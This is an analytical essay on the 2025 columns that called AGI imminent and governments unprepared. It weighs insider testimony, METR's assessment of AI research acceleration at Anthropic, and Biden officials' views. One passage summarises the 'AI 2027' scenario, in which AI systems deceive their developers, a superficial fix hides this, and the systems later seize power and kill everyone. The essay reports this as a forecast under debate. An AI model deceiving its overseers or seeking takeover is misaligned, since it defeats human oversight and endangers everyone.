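# The 2025 newspaper columns declaring that AGI was imminent and governments unprepared

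## The columns, their authors and what they claimed

In March 2025 two New York Times writers, Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably a few years away and that governments had no plan for it. They used AGI to mean an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, a definition that many researchers dispute. Klein made the case on March 4 in an episode of his interview podcast, and Roose made it on March 14 in his technology column. Several other prominent journalists published similar pieces between December 2024 and May 2025.

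Klein, an Opinion columnist and co-founder of the news site Vox, is best known for his work on American politics and policy. His guest was Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, who had left government in January. Roose works from San Francisco, has covered the technology industry since the early years of social media, and hosts the podcast Hard Fork with fellow technology journalist Casey Newton. He has continued to write about AI, including a book on the feuds among the field's leaders, which KLCC covered in *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026).

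Klein's podcast belongs to the Opinion section, but much of what he said about timing came from other people. The description of the episode, The New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, opens with the claim that AGI will arrive in a couple of years, then adds, "That's what people tell me." Roose's column ran as technology coverage, but it begins with eight paragraphs that each start "I believe."

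Klein had also changed his mind. The day after the episode came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reminded readers in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that two years earlier Klein had found much of what chatbots wrote "surprisingly hollow."

### Language models, scaling and reasoning models

The systems at issue are large language models, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. During training, a program compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The resulting model can translate, summarize and write working computer code, but it also hallucinates, which means it presents false statements as fact.

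For several years developers improved these models mainly by scaling, which meant training larger models with more data and computing power. By late 2024 skeptics were arguing that scaling had begun to produce smaller improvements. Marcus's favorite example was GPT-4.5, a large and expensive model that OpenAI released to mixed reviews shortly before Klein's episode.

Reasoning models gave developers a second way to make progress, besides scaling. They train a language model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The resulting model works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Roose, who had watched reasoning models improve sharply on competition mathematics, found a plateau implausible, though in early 2025 a reader who thought progress came only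 from scaling had some reason to expect one.

### From December 2024 to May 2025

Newton published the first of the columns, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, in his newsletter Platformer on December 5, 2024, prompted by a conference in Berkeley the month before. He sorted AI's critics into two camps. Outsiders, writing on social networks and in newsletters, tended to hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while people who worked on the technology tended to hold that it was real and dangerous. Newton sided with the second camp. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter-trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, and his file of actual uses, which ranged from detecting bank scams to piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. He argued at most length with Marcus, though he granted that Marcus did not hold the crude version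 of the outsiders' view. Marcus replied by email that most exponential growth stops, giving the example of babies, who double in size every month or two "until they don't."

That same December, a funder of AI reporting wrote in Nieman Lab, a site about the future of news, that newsrooms should put serious money and attention into AGI. Klein's *Now is time of monsters* (2025), written eight days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, listed four upheavals: a maturing AI, Trump's return, a warming planet and falling birthrates. The election forecaster Nate Silver posted "It's time to come to grips with AI" on January 27, a date he gives in *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review*. He chose a narrower target than Newton had, accusing the American left of being "totally out to lunch" on the subject, and noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had mentioned AI in only one tweet.

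Thomas Friedman, the Times's foreign affairs columnist, followed Klein and Roose with a column from Beijing on March 25. In the text syndicated in the Oman Observer, *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), he announced the coming "birth of artificial general intelligence" and said Trump and Xi Jinping should meet about it at once. He relied mainly on Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, who expected a superintelligent machine (one that surpasses the best humans) probably before Trump's term ended. Mundie's thinking also shaped a much longer piece that Friedman published after July, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*. In it, Friedman compared the technology's progress to water at 211.9 degrees Fahrenheit, a tenth of a degree short of steam, but he named no year.

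Joshua Rothman, a staff writer at The New Yorker, was less sure of the future than the other columnists. His spring essay asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough. He laid out two scenarios when he discussed the essay on the magazine's radio program, in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*. In one, AI learns to improve itself, arrives within a year or two, and leaves the public almost no chance to intervene. In the other, it takes a while, and parents, teachers and lawmakers can still decide what they want from it. By April 9, the Columbia Journalism Review interview *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025) had grouped Klein, Roose, Newton and Rothman together and described their message as aimed above all at progressive journalists and policymakers.

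The most extreme forecast appeared in the Times on May 15, when the conservative columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo had left the company because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He and several collaborators had written "AI 2027," a month-by-month scenario of about 50 pages. He later said on a Lawfare podcast that it was their best guess, at each point, about what was most likely to happen next.

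In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) had Kokotajlo go through the scenario step by step. In early 2027, AI agents that work like remote employees become good enough to replace software engineers. Automated coding speeds up AI research, and then AI systems take over the research as well. Superintelligence follows within a year. Because of the race with China, the American government keeps saying yes, and even creates special economic zones with no red tape where the new systems can build robot factories. In the third quarter of 2027, the leading company finds signs that its systems are deceiving it and must choose between an easy fix and a thorough one. If it chooses the easy fix, the problem is only hidden, and the systems wait until they have enough hard power and then kill everyone. In the gentler ending, the systems stay under control, hardly anyone has a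 job, and whoever commands the machines holds political power.

Douthat questioned the predicted speed. He said a superintelligence might design a perfect robot plumber, but someone would still have to find land for the factory and secure the supply chains. He would bet on five to ten years between the design and large numbers of factories. He also raised reports that newer models hallucinated more, and said people may still prefer human plumbers, just as he would still hire a human research assistant. Kokotajlo thought the delay was plausible but politically unimportant, because if governments and companies have already put deceptive systems in charge, five years to turn things around is only somewhat better than one. He had begun to push back his dates before the interview, and his own guess was now 2028, a year later than the one in the title. By September he was arguing, on a podcast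 with Luisa Rodriguez, that AGI could come by 2029.

The Times published conflicting views on AGI. Douthat's May 16 newsletter, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025), offered three reasons to take the forecast seriously. The same day, the paper ran an article headed "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon." UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) promptly noted the contrast. Later that year, in *If you’re not worried about AI, time to take another look* (2025), another Times columnist, Dowd, relayed the warnings of two researchers who expect AI to destroy humanity.

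Commentators in Britain made a similar complaint, but there the government itself had given a short timeline for AGI. In July 2025, Harry Law wrote for CapX, a British opinion site, that ministers spoke of AGI in perhaps four years but did not act like it. The blog post *Taking AI seriously* (2025) reproduces his opening. In early 2026, The Spectator complained that Britain was falling behind even though Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, had predicted AGI before the 2029 election.

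### Why the wave came then

The events of January 20, 2025 and the following days help explain the columns. Trump took office on the 20th, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model good enough that Zvi (2025), in *AI #100*, thought it was at least arguably the bigger event. The same week brought many executive orders and Stargate, a plan for a claimed $500 billion of private investment in American AI infrastructure. DeepSeek had matched leading systems using older Nvidia chips. Investors took fright, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day, a record at the time, though its shares recovered within weeks. The episode gave people writing about policy a single story that connected China, chips and the new administration.

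In February, OpenAI released Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes long reports. Klein tried it and was impressed. The change of administration also turned officials such as Buchanan into private citizens who could call journalists. The people who called Klein stressed that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, which made it a story about a government that was then firing its own staff.

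Max Read, a technology critic who had identified the new mood in his newsletter that same week, accepted part of this. He wrote that models had become more reliable since 2022 and now often supplied checkable sources, and that more people with no stake in the industry had found uses for them. He gave little weight to what insiders were saying privately, since they had been saying much the same thing for years. He also suspected that Deep Research impressed people partly by its format, because a confident ten-page report is hard to fact-check. In *On the miraculous tradition in silicon*, the internet-politics scholar Dave Karpf suggested that, with federal agencies falling apart, it was very convenient to believe in a technology that would solve everything. That may help explain the mood of Klein's sources, but it has no bearing on whether they were right, and Karpf allowed that they might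 be.

### Four claims

The columns conflate four claims that could each be true without the others: that a company will soon announce AGI, that AI systems will soon be able to do most cognitive work, that governments are unprepared, and that preparation should start now. The dates the writers give refer to different things.

| Writer | What happens | By when | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton, December 2024 | AI transforms human life | No date | Firm on the change; says nobody knows whether language models will reach superintelligence |
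| Klein, March 2025 | AGI arrives | "A couple of years"; within Trump's term | Mostly on the word of others, whom he plainly believes |
| Roose, March 2025 | A company claims to have AGI | 2026 or 2027, possibly 2025 | "Probably"; allows for being a decade out |
| Friedman, March 2025 | AGI is born | "Very soon" | Treats it as settled, citing Roose and Mundie |
| Rothman, spring 2025 | Runaway self-improvement, or something slower | A year or two, or much longer | Undecided |
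| Kokotajlo to Douthat, May 2025 | Superhuman coders, then superintelligence | 2027 in the scenario, 2028 by his own guess | A best guess; Douthat doubts the speed |

In the syndicated copy, Oman Observer's *AI will soon be smarter than humans*, Roose forecast that in 2026 or 2027 one or more companies "will claim" to have built AGI. That is a modest prediction, because a company decides for itself when to make such an announcement, and Read pointed out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it a commercial reason to make one. Roose expected arguments over whether it was "real" AGI but thought they would mostly not matter, because people would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way. His column depends mainly on that loss, but his dates are for the companies' announcements. He later blurs the two when he writes that he would want preparation now even if AGI arrives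 a decade later than he expects, "in 2036, rather than 2026," which treats the year of a company's claim as the year AGI arrives. Eleven days later, Friedman cited Roose's dates as the dates by which "full-on AGI" was coming.

Klein's dates are less precise than they seem. Two to three years from March 2025 means between spring 2027 and spring 2028, while Trump's term runs to January 2029. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan himself expected that transformative AI would probably come before the end of the decade.

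Marcus, who put the chance of AGI within two or three years at almost zero, thought Klein showed "near-dogmatic certainty." His main evidence was Klein's remark about the most transformative technology in history "landing in a two- to three-year time frame." In the longer passage quoted in a forum post, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein is describing how policy conversations about AI tend to open and complaining about what follows, which is weaker than making the forecast himself. But he also told listeners who doubted AGI was coming that they should question their doubt, so Marcus had some basis for his reading of the tone. Marcus praised Buchanan for answering with a call for "intellectual humility." Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had meant humility about what to do, rather than about when AGI would come, and Marcus conceded that this might well be right.

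The writers all worried about unpreparedness, but their complaints differed. Roose made the broadest claim, that no realistic plan existed "at any level of government" to limit the risks or capture the benefits. Klein thought the problem went deeper than a missing plan, because "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare." Nobody could tell him what AGI would do to labor markets or to war, or which country would reach it first. Silver's complaint was about a political camp. Rothman doubted that the United States had a functional government to step in. Douthat's explanation was that people are bad at regulating against problems they have not yet suffered from, and he wondered whether limits on AI would have to wait for a fatal accident.

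Of the columns' claims, the call to start preparing now depends least on when AGI arrives, at least in Roose's version. Most of the advice he had heard was worth following with or without AGI, such as strengthening cybersecurity and modernizing the energy grid, so he could allow for AGI arriving ten years later and still reach the same conclusion. Newton asked only that people spend some time planning for a world in which scaling keeps working. Marcus's objection applies to other policies, which Klein and Buchanan spent much of their hour discussing, including limits on selling advanced chips to China and a huge build-out of data centers. In his view, these rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is close and that language models will achieve it.

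## Testimony from people at the AI companies

Klein opened his episode by telling listeners that "person after person," from AI labs and from government, "has been coming to me saying: It's really about to happen," as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. Roose listed the same kind of evidence first among his reasons for taking AI more seriously, under the heading "The Insiders Are Alarmed." Because readers could not inspect the companies' unreleased systems, they had to decide how much to trust the people who could.

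### "The Insiders Are Alarmed"

Roose argued, in the text carried by the Oman Observer, that the people building powerful AI have the best information about it because they use more advanced systems than the public sees, and that they tend to be the most worried about how fast it is improving. He found this disorienting because he had covered social media in 2010, when nobody inside Twitter, Foursquare or Pinterest was warning that their apps could cause societal chaos, and Mark Zuckerberg was not testing Facebook to see whether it could help someone create a bioweapon. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, so it is natural to assume that employees who emphasize those dangers are sincere.

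Roose quoted three chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems were coming into view that "start to point to AGI." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said AGI was probably "three to five years away." Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who dislikes the term AGI, told Roose in February 2025 that the world was a year or two from having a very large number of AI systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything." Roose also quoted Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the year before. Brundage said that short timelines, the view that AGI will probably arrive this decade, had become "a near-consensus" over the past year or two.

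These statements agree less than they seem to. Altman's has no date and would fit almost any promising system. If Hassabis was also counting from early 2025, Amodei's range ends in early 2027, a year before Hassabis's begins. Brundage's near-consensus allows for any date up to about 2030, and it is unclear whose consensus it was. Roose quotes it in a passage about San Francisco, just before he remarks that few people outside the Bay Area had heard of AGI. Together, the quotations support "probably by about 2030" better than Klein's two to three years.

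### Incentives and track records

Roose himself raised the objection that AI executives stand to profit from hype and might exaggerate. Marcus went further, arguing that the industry needs people to believe AGI is imminent because nothing else could justify its "lavish valuations," and that it had fooled many government officials who lacked technical training.

Three Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, made the fullest case against relying on insiders in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published in December 2024, before either column. They wrote that, until about a month earlier, the prevailing belief in the industry was that making models larger would keep working for the foreseeable future. Then three news organizations reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models, and many insiders changed their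 message. The three scientists thought the old belief had lasted so long mainly because industry leaders kept vouching for it. They also cited self-driving cars, about which the industry had been too optimistic for most of a decade.

The newsletter *AI Snake Oil* weighs the reasons for trusting insiders against the reasons for discounting them. It argues that technical expertise is a weak reason to trust them, because academia has just as much of it. Insiders also have an incentive to say things "in their commercial interests," and a record of doing so. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted this passage. A blog note by jsr6720, *AI Hype machine*, reproduces the newsletter's example of Ilya Sutskever, the best-known champion of scaling. While Sutskever was at OpenAI and the company needed to raise money, he had reason to talk scaling up. By late 2024 he was running a start-up with far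 less capital, and he had begun to talk about the industry running out of training data.

The Sutskever example also shows a weakness in arguments from incentives. Narayanan and his co-authors explain both his optimism and his later pessimism by what he stood to gain, and the same method seems able to explain anything he could have said. An incentive to make a claim is a reason to give it less weight, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

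An insider's track record is a better test, and the insiders had done badly on dates. Read had heard such whispers for years and thought that insiders, however clever, had little credibility left on dates. He didn't list any dated forecasts that had failed, though, and a 2022 prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027 had not yet failed in March 2025. The insiders had also been broadly right about the direction of progress, and Read agreed that the models had improved. A reader in March 2025 could reasonably have trusted the companies' staff that the next models would be better, while doubting any year they gave for AGI.

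Some insiders have since made statements that are harder to explain by self-interest, since an executive who cared only about the share price would have little reason to ask for a slowdown. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are also among the signers of a joint statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced on his site. It warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need the option to "buy time."

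Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, a December 2024 reply to Newton in a newsletter critical of the technology industry, argues that alarm about superintelligence helps the companies by steering regulation in directions that suit them. It says this is why Altman pressed the idea so hard once politicians began discussing rules for AI after ChatGPT's release. This may well be true of some lobbying, but it explains less well why people would resign over safety, as Kokotajlo did. It also assumes that listeners hear "dangerous" as "valuable."

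### Karpf on miracles

In *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, Karpf accepted that Klein's sources were sincere and knew things he did not. But he found the timing too convenient and thought he heard "a faint hint of desperation" in what they said. He called their reasoning miraculous, after an old cartoon in which the middle step of a scientist's proof is a miracle.

Karpf described a habit of reasoning backward that is common to science fiction and venture capital. An investor who is sure AGI will come within a decade reasons that the world will first need far more chips and energy, assumes breakthroughs in both, and funds the start-ups most likely to deliver them. Karpf did not object to investors betting spare money this way, but he did object to people in power planning this way. They could wreck the air traffic control agency because they expect AI to replace the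 controllers soon, or give up on climate targets because they expect AI to find a solution. He wrote that scientific research can produce miracles, but "not on any set deadline," and that each problem it solves exposes others that are just as hard.

This is a good objection to policies that need AGI to arrive on time, but it explains less well why insiders expected AGI. Karpf himself noted that Altman and Amodei had insisted for years that AGI was just over the horizon, long before Trump's second term gave anyone a new reason to hope for rescue. Read was also skeptical of Klein's sources, but he held against them that they had been repeating the same prediction for years, which makes Karpf's account of their motives less likely.

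### How many witnesses are there?

Klein's phrase "person after person" suggests that the evidence was piling up, but that depends on how those people came to their views. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a one-in-five chance that AGI is close, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that an insider is twice as likely to sound the alarm if AGI is close as if it is not. Hearing five alarmed insiders who formed their opinions separately would double the odds five times, to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If all five were repeating one colleague's impression, the odds would double only once, to 1 to 2, or about 33%.

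Klein's case seems closer to the second. People who expect AGI soon are more likely than others to take a job at a company trying to build it. Klein's sources came to him, and engineers who expect nothing dramatic have little reason to contact a columnist. Insiders also spend a lot of time with one another. In a passage that Read quotes, Roose says people at parties asked him twice in one month whether he was "feeling the AGI." Even the government sources may not have been independent, if Marcus was right that officials got their beliefs from the companies.

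Selection also weakens Roose's comparison with 2010. OpenAI and Anthropic were started by people who already expected AI to become extremely powerful and possibly dangerous, and they hired others who agreed, whereas few people joined Pinterest because they thought it might transform society. Some of the alarm Roose encountered therefore predates the models. Brundage's remark is the most useful of the four that Roose quotes because it describes a shift over a year or two, and a change of mind is more informative than a belief someone brought to the job. Even so, a shift like that could come from new results or from colleagues persuading one another, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

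Roose responded to such worries by arguing that even if readers ignored everyone with a stake in the outcome, enough credible independent voices would remain. He named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and Buchanan, whose position as a witness raises separate questions. The argument about company valuations hardly applies to Hinton, who left Google in 2023, or to Bengio, who is a university professor.

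But people outside the companies lack the inside knowledge that was supposed to make insiders worth hearing. Hinton and Bengio were judging mostly from published results, as were the academics who disagreed with them. Hinton and Bengio's agreement with the companies' staff shows that a well-informed person with nothing to sell could expect AGI soon, but it does not confirm what the staff said they were seeing. It is doubtful that the staff could see much that others could not, at least in early 2025. DeepSeek had matched a leading American reasoning model within months of its release, and seeing a model a few months early does not help much in forecasting three years ahead.

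### Newton's internal and external critics

Newton divided AI's critics into external ones, who write about it online, and internal ones, who work on it, including researchers who study AI and staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This division also separated good witnesses from bad. He thought the external critics were "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while the practitioners kept raising the ceiling. This is a fair complaint about anyone who judges the technology by its silliest mistakes, because a system's worst errors are weak evidence of how quickly its best work is improving.

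The distinction between internal and external critics fails as a guide to whom to believe, though, because insiders disagree once researchers are counted among them. Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptics who research AI for a living and also write a newsletter about it. Newton's definition, as worded, makes them internal critics, but their conclusions put them with the external ones.

Disconnect had a different objection to Newton's division of skeptics into two camps. It argued that many belong to neither, because AI can work badly and still be dangerous, and whether it is "real" depends on the product under discussion. The reply also complained that the stories in Newton's file of AI uses were overwhelmingly positive and that many did not show what he suggested. And it brought up his record on cryptocurrency. In 2021 Newton had wondered aloud whether crypto's skeptics had simply reached an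 age at which they no longer wanted to understand anything new. By January 2024 he was saying on his podcast that he deeply regretted trying to "keep an open mind" about crypto, because almost everything he had written on it was irrelevant at best and at worst had encouraged people to lose a lot of money.

The crypto episode is a reason to be careful with Newton's judgment of industry sources, but it is not evidence about language models. Read made a more useful request when he told CJR that a prominent believer in AI should explain why AI's promises deserve trust when crypto's did not. He had already given part of the answer in his own newsletter, where he noted that people with no stake in AI had found it useful. He also wanted journalists to keep some distance from the industry and stop borrowing its framework when they wrote about it, advice that did not depend on AI failing.

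### Checking the insiders: METR at Anthropic

In 2025 the people who could see inside the AI companies had something to gain. An outside group with access to internal data would not, and the closest thing to that so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies, as Chan and Huamani note, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

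METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the increase came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

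The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score so that models released years apart can be compared. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 until then. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating them by when most of its employees could use them. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

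METR's 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the drop, according to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

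METR combined the index with the interviews and with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be graded. They would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher they interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

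In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees told METR on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research progresses, since an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. But a columnist who had talked to those employees would have heard the figure of 12. In May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic, METR (2026) had already found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at estimating such things.

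Anthropic's official statements instead erred toward understatement. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version of that report, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Marcus's argument about valuations would lead one to expect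 exaggeration, but here the company chose the lower description and had a reason to do so.

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where a redaction mattered, but it could not show key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

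METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. Readers still have to trust METR's account, but METR has no shares to sell and published the reasons it might be wrong.

METR's result supports the insiders of 2025 on one point. Even its lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, means that progress at Anthropic had not slowed, contrary to what many skeptics expected. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The result does not give a date for AGI. It covers one company and well-specified tasks, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on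 its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life."

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes routinely tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them the kind of access its internal risk teams have. METR had planned to check the division of computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through.

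## Testimony from former Biden White House officials

Roose counted Ben Buchanan among the credible independent voices on AI, and Klein interviewed him for a full episode. Buchanan had worked in the White House from 2021 to January 2025, first on technology and national security and later as special adviser on AI. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser who had backed Buchanan's early proposals, also gave a public warning about AI just before leaving office. Their statements are the best evidence that people in government, as well as at AI companies, expected very large changes soon. Both men were more cautious than the headlines on their interviews suggested, and both have since explained what they based their views on.

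### Sullivan's call to Axios

Sullivan called Axios with three days left in his job. The resulting *Behind the Curtain* column, published on January 18, 2025, carried his "catastrophic" warning that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America won the race to build it.

Much of the alarm comes from the columnists themselves. They put "catastrophic" in quotation marks, but none of the sentences they quote from Sullivan contains the word. The remark that the AI race makes the Manhattan Project look tiny is also theirs. Sullivan said the results of American failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative." He had in mind lethal weapons in many more hands, mass disruption of jobs and a flood of misinformation. He also said that he was "not an AI doomer" and that the country could seize the technology's opportunities if it managed the risks.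 His quoted remarks don't mention AGI or give a date for it.

Sullivan had said much the same at a White House briefing on January 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). When a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration, he chose the speed and scale of AI, passing over China and Russia as the easy answers. He said AI would either "work for us" or "work against us."

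In the Axios interview, he worried most about who controlled the technology. Governments had been behind nuclear weapons, the space program and the internet, but private companies were building AI, and he thought Washington would need a new kind of relationship with them. The interview is good evidence that a senior official ranked AI among the most serious security problems. It is weak evidence about when AGI would arrive, because someone could hold all of these views and still expect it to take 20 years.

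### Buchanan's forecast and Klein's headline

Buchanan told Klein that extraordinarily capable systems were likely within a few years. He gave the standard definition of AGI, which Marcus quotes and considers reasonable, but he disliked the term and was not sure the coming systems would meet the full definition. Based on the trend, he expected them to come close.

The Times titled the episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming," but Buchanan had not claimed to know this and had hedged on whether the result would be AGI. He had also left the government by March, as a commenter on a forum post of the same name pointed out, adding that the new administration was deliberately breaking with whatever the old one had learned. The headline is more accurate as a description of opinion within government. Marcus thought the forecast was wrong but called it absurd to pretend that the idea lacked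 support in high places, and he listed Elon Musk as a believer inside the new administration.

Buchanan has repeatedly described gaps in the government's understanding of AI, although "knows" also suggests that officials had evidence the public lacked. In December 2024, while still in office, he said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the government had understood earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons because it paid for them. It had understood them better, he said, than many officials now understood the most advanced AI (CSIS transcript, *International AI Policy*, 2024). In early 2026 he told the podcast Practical AI that Washington had no "built in knowledge" of AI because the government had not paid for its development.

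In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that AI tools were unavailable on government computers, even on unclassified networks, for basically his whole time in the White House. Klein, who had been impressed by Deep Research, had more hands-on experience of the newest models than a serving official could easily get at work.

The government had some information of its own. The Biden administration required companies to hand over safety test results, and OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let the AI Safety Institute examine models before release. Sullivan has said that his staff wrote him regular memos about DeepSeek for well over a year before it released the model that startled investors. An official could learn from such material what the next model would do, or how close a Chinese rival had come, but neither man has cited it as his reason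 for expecting AGI.

Buchanan's stated reason is scaling. He told ChinaTalk that he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, before he took office, as researchers worked out scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as its developers add computing power, data and size. He credits a January 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, with putting "real math" behind an intuition that a few people already had. GPT-3, a much larger model than its predecessors, followed in May and seemed to confirm it. That summer Buchanan argued in Foreign Affairs that policymakers should focus on who had the most computing power rather than the most data. He arrived at the White House with hypotheses he thought sound but "couldn't prove to anyone." Chris McGuire, a colleague there, also recalls in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that the team had a theory in 2021 and 2022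 that the scaling laws would hold.

This gives Buchanan a better record than most of the people who called Klein. In 2020 he published a specific claim about what drives progress, and the next five years bore it out. The 2020 paper measured how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as its developers spend more on training. But estimating a date for AGI also requires judging how good a predictor has to be before it can do most cognitive work, which the scaling laws don't establish.

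Klein did not press Buchanan on whether the trend was still holding. Marcus complained that the two never discussed reports that OpenAI's Orion project, the intended GPT-5, was late and disappointing. They also did not discuss comments in which Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the investor Marc Andreessen seemed to say that pure scaling was reaching diminishing returns. Both were obvious topics to raise with someone extrapolating from a trend. Buchanan might have had good answers, since reasoning models had opened a second route to improvement.

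The government's actions, even its limits on chip sales to China, may not show what it believed about AGI. Buchanan says the limits never needed AGI to justify them, and that the official case cited nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Gregory Allen, who interviewed him at CSIS, observed that the reasons officials must give by law need not be all the reasons they have. Buchanan replied that he wouldn't speak for his colleagues, but that he himself had long had no doubt that advanced AI mattered for national security. In the same interview he described the new general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion." Three months later, out of office, he discussed AGI with Klein, though he may only have been freer to talk by then.

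### "Intellectual humility"

The most disputed passage of the episode began when Klein complained that conversations about AI policy became vague once he asked what to do. The Biden administration had kept nearly everything voluntary, and Klein asked whether the policy debate was about anything at all. Buchanan answered that there should be "an intellectual humility here."

Marcus had read this as doubt about when AGI would come, and Klein as doubt about what to do. The longer extract in the forum post almost settles the question in Klein's favor, because in it Buchanan is confident about the timing but unsure how to respond. In the part Marcus's quotation omits, Buchanan says that before taking a policy action "you have to have some understanding" of what you are doing and why. He then says that a person can "draw the lines on the graph," conclude that the technology is coming pretty soon,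 and still have no 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028.

Near the end of the episode is another line about policy that Marcus admired, in which Buchanan says he can see which decisions the new administration will face but doesn't know what the answers will be in 2027. Although the line is about policy, Marcus thought people should apply its humility more widely. He could have found better support for this in Buchanan's doubts about whether the systems would amount to AGI.

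One commenter on the forum argued that if officials really believed a few companies were about to upend the balance of power, they would be trying to nationalize the companies or ban the work, so their calm proved that the government "hasn't a clue." The commenter assumed that a drastic step would obviously help, but Buchanan said he did not know whether it would. A better objection is that governments are slow. Buchanan said the theory behind chip controls was already worked out when his group began pushing for them in 2021, but the controls did not come out until October 2022. An administration that waited until 2027 to see what was needed could easily still be arguing about it in late 2028. Buchanan's partial answer was that his team had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute so that its successors would not have to start from nothing.

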